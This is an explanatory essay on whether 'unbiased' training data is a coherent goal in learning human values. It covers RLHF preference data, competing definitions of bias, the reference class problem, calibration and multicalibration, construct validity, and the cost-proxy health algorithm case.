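# Is Unbiased Training Data a Coherent Target When Learning Human Values?

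## What does it mean to call training data unbiased?

Training data are the examples from which a machine learning system learns. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, learn first from huge amounts of text and later, in part, from human judgments about which answers are good. Developers collect these judgments because nobody knows how to write down what people want from an answer in a form that a computer could optimise. This is part of value learning, the wider project of inferring what people value from their choices, statements or behaviour so that an AI system can act on it. People who work on value learning often say that the data should be unbiased, but the word has several meanings, and an actual dataset can be unbiased in one sense and biased in another.

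### From human judgments to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect a preference dataset, usually by having people called annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and use it to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

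*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, includes a small preference dataset. Participants compared two answers to a query and chose one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The researchers asked for an overall preference and did not present more personalised answers as better. Of 972 judgments, they dropped 151 for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour, leaving 821 from 87 people. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were especially unstable, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

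None of this looks improper, but somebody decided who would take part, what to ask them, which judgments to discard and which of the rest to count. A different decision on any of these would have produced a different dataset.

A reward model turns such choices into scores, usually by way of the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model sets the chance that an annotator prefers A at

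P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is preferred, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The labels may come from annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic checks, and their source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

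RLHF is now only one stage of training. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Many new projects use AI feedback instead of human annotators, and the mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is not public. When AI feedback replaces annotators, the same worry about bias applies to the AI judge's preferences.

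### The formula and its missing term

In June 2020, people shared an image in which an AI tool had sharpened a blurred picture of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the tool's training set held mostly pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) quotes the exchange as an example of a popular view among AI researchers, that the way to fix a biased system is to use better data. Stinson disagrees, arguing that algorithms can be biased too.

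LeCun also describes two skewed datasets but no unbiased one. This leaves open whether the faces in an unbiased dataset should match the population of the United States, that of the world, or the people likely to use the tool.

Statistics has a precise definition of bias, and it shows where the difficulty lies. An estimator is a procedure for working out an unknown quantity from a sample. Write θ for the true quantity and θ̂ for the estimate. Then

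Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average estimate over many samples collected in the same way. The estimator is unbiased when the difference is zero. Strictly, then, "unbiased" describes a way of collecting and using data. A single sample can land far from the truth even though the procedure behind it is unbiased, so "unbiased data" is shorthand for data from an unbiased procedure.

Suppose a company wants to estimate what share of people prefer short answers to long ones. The share is 70% among people under forty and 40% among everyone else. The company samples its own users at random, and 80% of them are under forty, so its estimate will average 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64%. If the target θ is the share among the company's users, the bias is zero. If θ is the share among all adults in a country where half the adults are under forty, the true figure is 55% and the bias is plus nine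 points. If θ is the share among people forty and over, the bias is plus twenty-four points. The data and the procedure are the same in each case, and so is the expected estimate, E[θ̂]. But nothing in the data determines θ, so the bias, E[θ̂] − θ, is undefined until someone specifies it.

### Wrong cases, wrong readings, wrong outcomes

People who complain of biased data may mean that the data cover the wrong people or cases. This is called sampling bias or representation bias. Stinson discusses Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car rides to help a city decide which roads to repair. Smartphones were more common in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones, so the app over-reported bumps in rich neighbourhoods. Perfect detection of the bumps that users drove over would not have fixed this.

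Measurement bias occurs when the right cases are sampled but recorded wrongly. Suppose the company has now sampled exactly the people it cares about, but one in ten presses the wrong button at random. A tenth of the 64% who prefer short answers are recorded as preferring long ones, and a tenth of the other 36% are recorded as preferring short ones, so the recorded share preferring short answers is 61.2%. These random errors bias the result towards one half, and collecting more of the same data will not help. Other distortions systematically favour one answer. Lambert notes, for instance, that the way an interface displays choices influences what people prefer.

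Researchers often cannot tell from the numbers alone which fault produced them. If annotators choose short answers too often, the cause might be too many young annotators or a screen layout that makes long answers tiresome to read. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general point that different types of bias may have very similar effects on data, and that their interpretation depends on prior assumptions.

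Moral bias can exist even when the cases and the readings are both right. In the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classrooms in alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors, and Stinson points out that fixing the dataset would have meant forcing new surnames on people. The fault lay in which children went without lessons, and recognizing it as a fault requires a view about fair treatment.

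Statistical and moral complaints about bias can conflict. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish bias as a gap between a model's picture of the world and the real world from bias as a gap between that picture and an ideal world. A model that predicts lower educational attainment for people from developing countries may be unbiased in the first sense, because its prediction matches the statistics, but biased in the second, because the inequality should not exist.

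In their own study, Choi and colleagues measured how language models portray the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They chose the real world as their reference, because they considered it unrealistic to treat all countries as identical, and compared each model's simulated votes on 66 failed resolutions with the votes countries actually cast. No such record exists for questions such as which country is more "uncooperative", so they built a "pseudo unbiased status" from voting behaviour. In another test, they told the model that a resolution had failed because of a veto, when nobody had vetoed it, and asked which country had most likely cast it. They counted any concentration of blame on one country as bias. But a model that followed the historical record of vetoes would also name some countries more often than others, and by a real-world standard that would look like accuracy.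 The researchers could measure bias only after choosing a baseline for each test, and at least one of those baselines could reasonably have been different.

### Bias as departure from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias broadly enough to cover all of these complaints: it "simply refers to deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. They cite figures in which women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions are biased relative to the general population. The percentages alone cannot establish whether either profession is morally biased, because that depends on further facts and on a moral standard.

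Their clearest case about training data is a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. If its makers intend it for the whole United States, the data are badly biased, because the car may pick up local driving customs. The same data may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh. A second case is an algorithm for allocating health care. Its developers may train it on data that reflect a fairer distribution than the present one, deliberately introducing a statistical bias so that the algorithm does not perpetuate a moral one.

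Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, object that the definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from a performance standard, yet nobody would call either "biased" for that reason. They prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022).

Kelly takes bias to be a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. This excludes accidents and random error, as well as departures from norms that some group merely happens to follow. But Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of someone who consistently mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", which departs systematically from a norm but does not sound like a bias. Part of Kelly's answer is that typical biases break a symmetry, roughly the requirement to treat like cases alike.

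Kelly also separates a critical sense of the word, as in a biased judge, from a neutral one, as in a biased coin, which simply lands on one side more often than a fair coin would. The neutral sense has some history. In an excerpt from the book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kelly traces the word to lawn bowls, whose players used balls weighted on one side so that they would roll in a curve. Antony (2022) goes further and treats the neutral sense, a mere "bent or tendency", as the fundamental one.

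Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a neutral, non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly uses the distinction between the neutral and pejorative senses to defend the account against counterexamples and to answer sceptics about the external world, and Berker argues that it fails in both cases. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), disputes the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

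Statistical bias, E[θ̂] − θ, is the same whether or not the English word "biased" always implies criticism. The dispute over the word matters more when people demand unbiased data, because that sounds like a moral demand even when the only evidence that it has been met is statistical. If Berker is right, calling data biased already criticizes them, so "biased, but harmlessly so" is an odd thing to say. Kelly's view, if correct, lets us describe the Pittsburgh data as biased relative to the whole country without deciding whether that is a problem.

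### Three candidate verdicts

Suppose a company says it has trained a model on unbiased human preferences. The claim might be contradictory, because no data could fit it. It might be incomplete, and neither true nor false until the company says what standard it measures bias against. Or it might be complete as it stands, because one standard takes priority over the others and everyone can be assumed to mean that one.

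One argument that unbiased training data is a contradiction starts from what learning requires. Any body of evidence fits many different generalisations, so a learner needs some assumption beyond the evidence to settle on one. Johnson defends the view that biases are these assumptions, with the slogan "bias exists anywhere induction does". On that view, an unbiased learner could learn nothing. But this conclusion is about learners, and a dataset might represent its population perfectly even if the system that learns from it still needs assumptions. To extend the conclusion to data, one would have to show that the data must meet several standards at once and that those standards conflict. Danks and London describe such a conflict, in which a variable such as gender carries useful information that the law or morality forbids using. Using it violates one standard and ignoring it violates another,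 and they conclude that the meaning of "unbiased" is then no longer clear. But a system that cannot meet every standard may still meet one of them, so proving a contradiction also requires showing that none of the conflicting standards can be given up.

According to the incompleteness verdict, "unbiased" needs a target just as "nearby" needs a place. The Pittsburgh data and the survey of short answers both support this, since changing only the target turned unbiased data into biased data. Showing how much a target has to specify would support it further. A target may have to settle which group each annotator stands for, which is a form of what philosophers call the reference class problem, and whether a click on "A much better" captures what it is supposed to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. The verdict also needs some evidence that stating a target provides a usable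 guarantee, and there is some from official statistics. In *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) study how a learning algorithm can make unbiased predictions for a given finite population by relying on the known design of the samples rather than an assumed model of the world. For human values, it is still an open question whether θ names a definite quantity, and if it does not, stating a population will not be enough to give "unbiased" a complete meaning.

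Defending the remaining verdict, that the phrase is already complete, requires a standard that binds anyone who sets out to learn human values, whatever they plan to do with the result. Candidates include counting every living person equally, or asking what people would want if they were well informed. Kelly's account leaves room for such a standard, since a genuine norm does not depend on anyone choosing it. According to Choi and colleagues, research on bias in machine learning already tends to assume a single ideal, equal treatment of all demographic groups, though they set it aside for countries. A defender could reply that the ideal was only ever meant for people. The harder problem is that people disagree about which norms are genuine. Johnson observes that, on Kelly's account, this is why they accuse each other of bias. One side may still be right, but a company that calls its data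 unbiased would have to show that the norm behind the claim is more than its own preference.

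## Does unbiased data require choosing a reference class?

A survey that is unbiased for a company's users can be badly biased for a whole country, so a claim to have unbiased data needs to specify a population. Philosophers of probability have struggled with a similar dependence, which they call the reference class problem, since the nineteenth century. A reference class is the group whose frequencies someone uses to assign a probability to one of its members. The problem has no agreed solution. If it applied to datasets as it does to predictions, choosing a population would mean solving it, and stating the population might not be enough to make "unbiased" a coherent description.

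### One person, many classes

In December 1991, officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total for all eight, so the court had to estimate seven loads that nobody had weighed. A government statistician based the estimate on the amounts found on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, recounts legal scholars' objection that the statistician could also have used all smugglers at the airport, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or smugglers in general, and would have reached a different total each time. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would have been very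 low.

John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Hans Reichenbach later named it and gave the most influential advice for dealing with it, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer people, and the narrowest contains only the person in question. An earlier estimate in the Shonubi case had in effect used that class, by multiplying Shonubi's last load by eight, and a court vacated the resulting judgment for lack of "specific evidence". Some classes also can't be ranked by narrowness. Men over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither contains the other. Reichenbach thought that when two such classes have different frequencies and nobody has data on their overlap, no formal rule can settle the matter and one should study the overlap.

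Wesley Salmon suggested looking for a homogeneous class, one in which no further subdivision would change the frequency. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) points out that nobody can confirm this condition with a finite amount of data, because it covers every possible subdivision.

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that could guide belief, not just frequentism, which defines probability as the relative frequency of an outcome in a class. On the classical view, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so it depends on how one divides up the cases. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on how one describes the set-up. Subjectivists treat probability as degree of belief, and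 permissive ones can escape the problem by allowing any beliefs that are consistent with one another. But it is then unclear why anyone should act on such a probability. The usual remedy is to require beliefs to match known frequencies, which brings back the problem of choosing which frequencies to match.

Hájek divides the reference class problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what a person's probability of surviving the next fifteen years really is. Hájek dissolves it by treating all probability as conditional. The person has one probability of survival given that they are forty and another given that they smoke heavily, and there is no further fact about what their probability is. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities to rely on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

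### Hu's argument about calibration

Courts, lenders and hospitals use algorithms that give each person a risk score. A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive a score of r, a share r turn out positive:

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r

where Y is the outcome and s(X) is person X's score. Calibration within groups requires the same equation to hold inside each group, such as each race or sex. Its defenders often say that calibrated scores then "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to, so that a judge or doctor can take them at face value. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that they do not.

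For example, a hospital's algorithm might give 100 patients a score of 0.5 for the chance of readmission within twelve weeks, 50 of whom return. Half the patients live north of the river and half live south, and 25 from each side return, so the score is calibrated on both sides. But 40 of the 50 patients over sixty-five return, while only 10 of the 50 younger patients do. When the same scores and outcomes are grouped by age, the score of 0.5 corresponds to a readmission rate of 80% for older patients and 20% for younger ones, so it is no longer calibrated within each group.

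A doctor with an older patient from the north could therefore defend either 50% or 80%. The two figures together do not determine the frequency for patients who are both older and northern. If each combination of age and side contains 25 patients, there could be anywhere from 15 to 25 returns among the older northerners, or 60% to 100%.

Hu builds a similar case from eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex, whose members all score 8 out of 10. The outcome occurs for 80% of people in each racial group, each age group and each combination of race and age, but for 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women. Emily is a twenty-year-old white woman, so the rate for her is 80% if we classify her by race or by age, 67.5% by sex, and 70% by all three together. Anyone who says that calibration by race fixes the meaning of Emily's score assumes that race is the right reference class for her and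 for everyone else the algorithm scores. Hu thinks that writers on fairness miss this because their imaginary people have only one characteristic, such as which of two rooms they are in, which leaves no second class to consider.

One might hope to require calibration in every group. Hu proves that only a perfect predictor could meet that demand. Suppose a predictor is wrong about at least one person, in that the score r differs from the actual outcome, 0 or 1. Form a group of everyone with the same score and the same outcome as that person. The frequency in this group is exactly 0% or 100%, which is not r, so the score is miscalibrated there. In the hospital example, the 50 patients who came back are such a group: they scored 0.5 and all of them returned. The only way to avoid every such group is to give each person a score equal to the outcome. (If outcomes are truly a matter of chance,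 the perfect predictor would instead give each person's true probability.)

The proof uses groups that nobody could identify beforehand, since no doctor can look up which patients will return. One can reasonably refuse to count these as groups. In that case, the proof no longer rules out calibration in every group that matters, but Hu's main argument still holds, because age and sex are in a patient's record.

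Hu adds that to know that calibrated scores mean the same thing, we would have to know that the calibrated groups include the right reference class for each person. But if we had a general method for finding that class, Hu argues, we could look up its frequency directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

A defender of calibration could make the weaker claim that, on average, the predicted outcome is as frequent among women who score 8 as among men who score 8. Hu accepts that this can be true but calls it "cold comfort" to a woman who wants to know whether her own score is right. Brian Hedden, a philosopher who defends calibration, aims for fairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership, a position between a claim about groups and a claim about individuals. Hu replies that a statistic about a group cannot establish why one member's score was wrong, since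 that member also belongs to many other groups.

### Three technical replies

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, agree that calibration in every group is infeasible, because it would essentially require perfect predictions. They instead require a predictor to be approximately calibrated in every group in a chosen collection at once, which they call multicalibration. The groups may overlap, and the collection may be enormous, such as every group definable by four attributes in a person's record, but each group must make up a reasonable share of the population.

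Their algorithm searches the collection for a group in which the predictions are off, shifts the predictions there, and searches again. Each shift reduces the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Since the Brier score cannot fall below zero, the search must end. In the hospital example, putting the two age groups into the collection moves the predictions from 0.5 to 0.8 for older patients and from 0.5 to 0.2 for younger ones, and the Brier score drops from 0.25 to 0.16. Unlike many other fairness requirements, multicalibration makes predictions more accurate as well as more even. But somebody still has to choose the collection. As Hu observes, an imperfect predictor must make its errors somewhere, so its predictions will remain miscalibrated for some groups outside the collection, and a person in one of those groups still has a reference class problem.

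Another reply starts from disagreement between models. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that two people who agree on the data cannot both keep models that differ substantially about many individuals. If the models differ by more than ε for at least a share ε of the population, those people can be divided into two groups according to which model gives the higher prediction. At least one group contains ε/2 of the population or more. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the actual frequency cannot be within ε/2 of both. The data therefore refute at least one model, and their procedure shifts that model's predictions in the group to match the frequency. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score by an amount of order ε³, so the models must agree almost everywhere after at most order 1/ε³ rounds.

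Suppose one model of the 100 patients uses only age and another uses only whether they live alone. Of the 50 who live alone, 40 return, and of the 50 who live with others, 10 do. Each model fits its own two groups exactly, but they disagree about 30 patients. (In practice each patient here would have to stand for many more, because small groups give unreliable frequencies.)

| Patients | Number | Returned | Age model | Household model | Both models, reconciled |
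|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, living alone | 35 | 32 (91%) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Over 65, living with others | 15 | 8 (53%) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 65 or under, living alone | 15 | 8 (53%) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 65 or under, living with others | 35 | 2 (6%) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The procedure finds that both models are wrong about the middle two groups and moves both predictions to 0.53. It leaves the other two groups alone because the models already agree there, even though both predict 0.80 for patients of whom 91% return. Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They imagine one world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God picked the rainy days at random before time began. No weather record could distinguish the two worlds, though each day's probability of rain is 0.5 in the first and either 0 or 1 in the second.

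Roth and Tolbert conclude from this theorem that predicting for many people at once eases the reference class problem. Reconciliation keeps the arbitrariness of individual predictions from adding up, so a hospital is not left with two equally well-supported models that recommend home visits for very different patients. It also takes little computation or data. If the starting models have Brier scores of at most 0.1, about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points are enough for 95% confidence that the final models agree to within 0.05 on 95% of people. The number of data points needed does not grow with how much information is recorded about each person.

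The result is less helpful for a single patient. Roth and colleagues consider Kasey, who falls in the 1% about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but suggest that because such cases are rare, an institution can send them to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. That is a sensible way to decide how to treat Kasey, but it doesn't determine which reference class Kasey belongs in. Roth and Tolbert accept this and claim to have resolved the problem only at scale.

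Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes overcome the problem for individuals as well. Classical statistics must trade off Reichenbach's two requirements because a model with many variables describes a narrow class but tends to overfit, memorising quirks of its data and predicting new cases badly. But some large networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz attributes this partly to their training algorithm, which tends to find simple solutions that ignore irrelevant features. Such a network would use a class that is narrow, reliable and homogeneous in the sense that matters for prediction. Buchholz limits the claim to certain settings with very detailed data, and grants that training can stop short of the best solution and that small changes to an input can fool some networks.

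Roth and Tolbert reject even this limited claim, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same individuals. If each network had found the right class, their predictions should match. Buchholz's main example, image classification, is also unusually easy. The pixels of a photograph usually determine whether it shows a cat, so nearly perfect prediction is possible, and Hu's argument does not apply to perfect predictors. Hospital records do not determine readmission in this way, and many cases that raise fairness concerns are more like readmission than image classification.

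### From a prediction to a dataset

The reference class problem arises when someone wants a probability for one person, such as Emily, and must decide which group's frequency to use. A company that surveys people about short and long answers starts with a population and wants to know what share of it prefers short ones. It assigns no probability to Emily, so the problem does not arise for its dataset. If the population is a country's adults and 55% of them prefer short answers, that share is a definite quantity whether or not individual adults have probabilities at all.

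Hu's impossibility proof does not apply to random sampling either. An imperfect predictor must be miscalibrated in some group, but a simple random sample of a country's adults is unbiased for every group of those adults at once. Over repeated samples, the share of sampled pensioners who hold a given view averages out to the true share among all pensioners. The same holds for left-handed pensioners or any other group, as long as the sample includes at least one member. Estimates for small groups will be noisy but still unbiased.

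The proof does have a counterpart for a stronger demand, that a dataset should mirror its population. Any sample smaller than the population leaves some people out, and the group of everyone left out makes up part of the population but none of the sample, so its proportions do not match. Only a census mirrors a population in every grouping, much as only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. A developer who promises a representative dataset in this sense has to say which proportions will match, which is the same kind of choice as selecting the groups for multicalibration.

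The lack of a default also carries over. Just as Emily belongs to many classes, a dataset can be a sample of many populations. The 87 people who compared chatbot answers in the study of personalised memory are at once some of the world's chatbot users, some of its research volunteers and some of its adults. Their judgments might be unbiased for one of these populations and not for the others, and the judgments themselves do not determine which one matters. (Whom developers ought to choose as annotators is a further question.)

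The technical replies cannot settle this choice, because each takes it as given. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim to prevent discrimination that arises during learning, and set aside any bias already in the training data. Buchholz makes the standard assumption that training cases and new cases come from the same distribution. Roth and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the distribution their data come from, which they assume represents the population of interest. If it does not, the guarantee can weaken a great deal. Suppose two reconciled models disagree only about people like Kasey, who make up 1% of the data but 20% of the city the hospital serves. The models then agree about 99% of the people in the data but only 80% of the people in the city.

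*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes three validated scores for the risk of heart disease, which doctors use to decide who should take aspirin. Researchers had derived the scores from different datasets. When others applied all three to a nationally representative population, the recommendation depended on the choice of score for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin. The paper proposes reconciliation for such conflicts and calls it a solution to the reference class problem, which is a stronger claim than Roth and Tolbert make. The claim skips a step, because doctors have to agree on whose outcomes to test the scores against before anyone can reconcile them, and they could reasonably choose the nation, their own region or their own clinic.

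A developer can sometimes collect data first and choose the population later. In the survey on short answers, if the company records ages, it can keep the 64% for its own users or reweight the same answers to get 55% for the country. It still has to choose between these figures before it can act on one. Reweighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of people changes but people of each kind behave as before. It fails if the company's older users like short answers more than older people elsewhere do, because the data don't show how non-users would answer. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a link between multicalibration and robustness to covariate shift. It extends multicalibration to some other changes by defining groups by outcomes as well as personal characteristics, but someone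 must still pick groups that capture the change.

Choosing a population is in one way easier than choosing a reference class, because a developer can simply decide to study a country's adults without needing a theory of probability to justify the decision. Hájek's treatment of probability suggests a parallel here. If bias is always relative to a population, there is no further fact about whether a dataset is biased in itself. In another way the choice is harder, because data cannot test it. When two models give a patient different chances of readmission, outcomes can refute one of them. But 64% can be exactly right for the company's users and 55% for the country, so further evidence will not show which figure the company should have wanted. That depends on what the figure is for and whose preferences ought to count.

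The original problem returns when a developer uses the data to serve one person. Suppose a chatbot has to decide how long an answer to give Emily. The chance that she wants a short one is 55% based on the national figure and 70% based on the figure for people under forty. Grouping her by profession, question or time of day would give other estimates. Even a perfectly unbiased national survey does not determine which estimate to use, and a chatbot that always uses the national figure treats "adults in this country" as the right reference class for everyone who talks to it.

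## Does unbiased data require choosing what to measure?

A company can choose a population, sample it perfectly and still collect misleading data, because what it records may not be what it wants to know. The survey on short answers records which button people press, which may be a better guide to which answers appeal to them than to which answers help them. The θ in the formula for bias is a specific quantity in a specific population, so someone has to choose the quantity as well as the population.

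Social scientists have long had methods for checking whether they are measuring the right thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that machine learning needs these methods, and that many of its harms come from confusing what people want to measure with what they can record.

### From height to social status

A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or health need. An operationalisation is the observable stand-in that one measures instead. Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, where the two almost coincide. If h is a person's true height, the nth reading is

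ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. But the errors have to be of the right kind. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would still leave both figures too high and the gap between them too wide.

Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, can't be measured directly. A researcher who uses income as a stand-in makes assumptions about how status relates to income and how true income relates to recorded income. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system mismeasured income by adding up wages over a rolling month, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Even a perfect record of income would understate the status of an artist with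 a fortune but a small income.

Social scientists judge a measure by its reliability and its validity. A reliable measure gives similar results each time, as long as the construct has not changed. One model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A reliable measure can still be wrong, like a clock that always runs ten minutes fast. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach compare construct validity to statistical unbiasedness, but they treat it as a matter of degree that one has to argue for, and they divide it into seven facets.

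| Facet | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive should get a higher status score than a barista. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
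| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct by mistake? | A status score that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that nobody used to build it? | Height should partly predict weight. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers believe about the construct? | People with low status scores should tend to have worse health. |
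| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A kitchen worktop set by standing height is useless to someone in a wheelchair. |

Content validity is hardest to establish for a contested construct, such as fairness, which people understand in conflicting ways. Some traditions require agreement on a single understanding before measurement. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which understanding they are using. That seems the only workable rule for something like helpfulness.

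*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites Jacobs and Wallach for the claim that measurement bias is inevitable. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that measuring a construct always involves assumptions, any of which may be false. It doesn't follow that at least one of them is false in every case.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 300 people in each group commit an offence. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest 200 of the offenders there and 100 in the second group's neighbourhood. A researcher who copies every record correctly will report arrest rates of 20% and 10%.

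These figures are unbiased as a measure of arrests, because nobody missed a person or misread a record. But if the researcher just changes the word "arrested" to "offended", the same dataset becomes badly biased. The figures are then too low by ten points for one group and twenty for the other, and they make one group look twice as criminal as the other.

The developers of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, substitute arrests for crimes by defining reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing COMPAS with similar tools would be falsely reassuring, because tools that all rely on arrests will tend to produce similar scores.

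Arrest records alone can't reveal the problem, because an arrest rate of 10% fits both a group in which 10% offend and the police catch everyone, and one in which half offend and the police catch one in five. Someone who knew an offender's chance of arrest in each neighbourhood could divide the arrest rate by it and recover the offending rate of 30% for both, but that chance has to be estimated from other sources. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes constructs that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are merely hard to collect, such as a detailed assessment of health needs. It recommends checking whether a conclusion holds for several stand-ins, or under several plausible assumptions about how the stand-in relates to the target.

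### Cost in place of need

The best-known real case is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex illnesses for extra-care programmes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

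The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and its scores were roughly calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, they point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to understate how ill Black patients were, just as accurate arrest records understate offending where police patrol less.

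Cost seemed a reasonable choice because the programmes existed partly to save money and sicker patients generally cost more. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Each algorithm also predicted the other outcomes reasonably well, so checking overall accuracy would have done little to reveal these differences.

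The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost instead cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That is a large improvement by one measure of health, but the programmes were meant for the patients who would benefit most, and counting conditions doesn't directly measure benefit. Someone with two treatable conditions might benefit more than someone with five untreatable ones.

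Optum, the manufacturer, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because doctors' expertise also influenced who was selected, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Obermeyer and colleagues had tested this and found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% that random selection at each level of risk would have produced. In October 2019, New York officials told Optum's parent company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to a letter quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

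A later federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination through such tools and requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar traits. This search could have flagged the algorithm for using age and sex, but the inputs would not have revealed its racial bias because they excluded race. In June 2026, after a court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, the US health department announced that the regulation's core protections remained in force (HHS, 2026).

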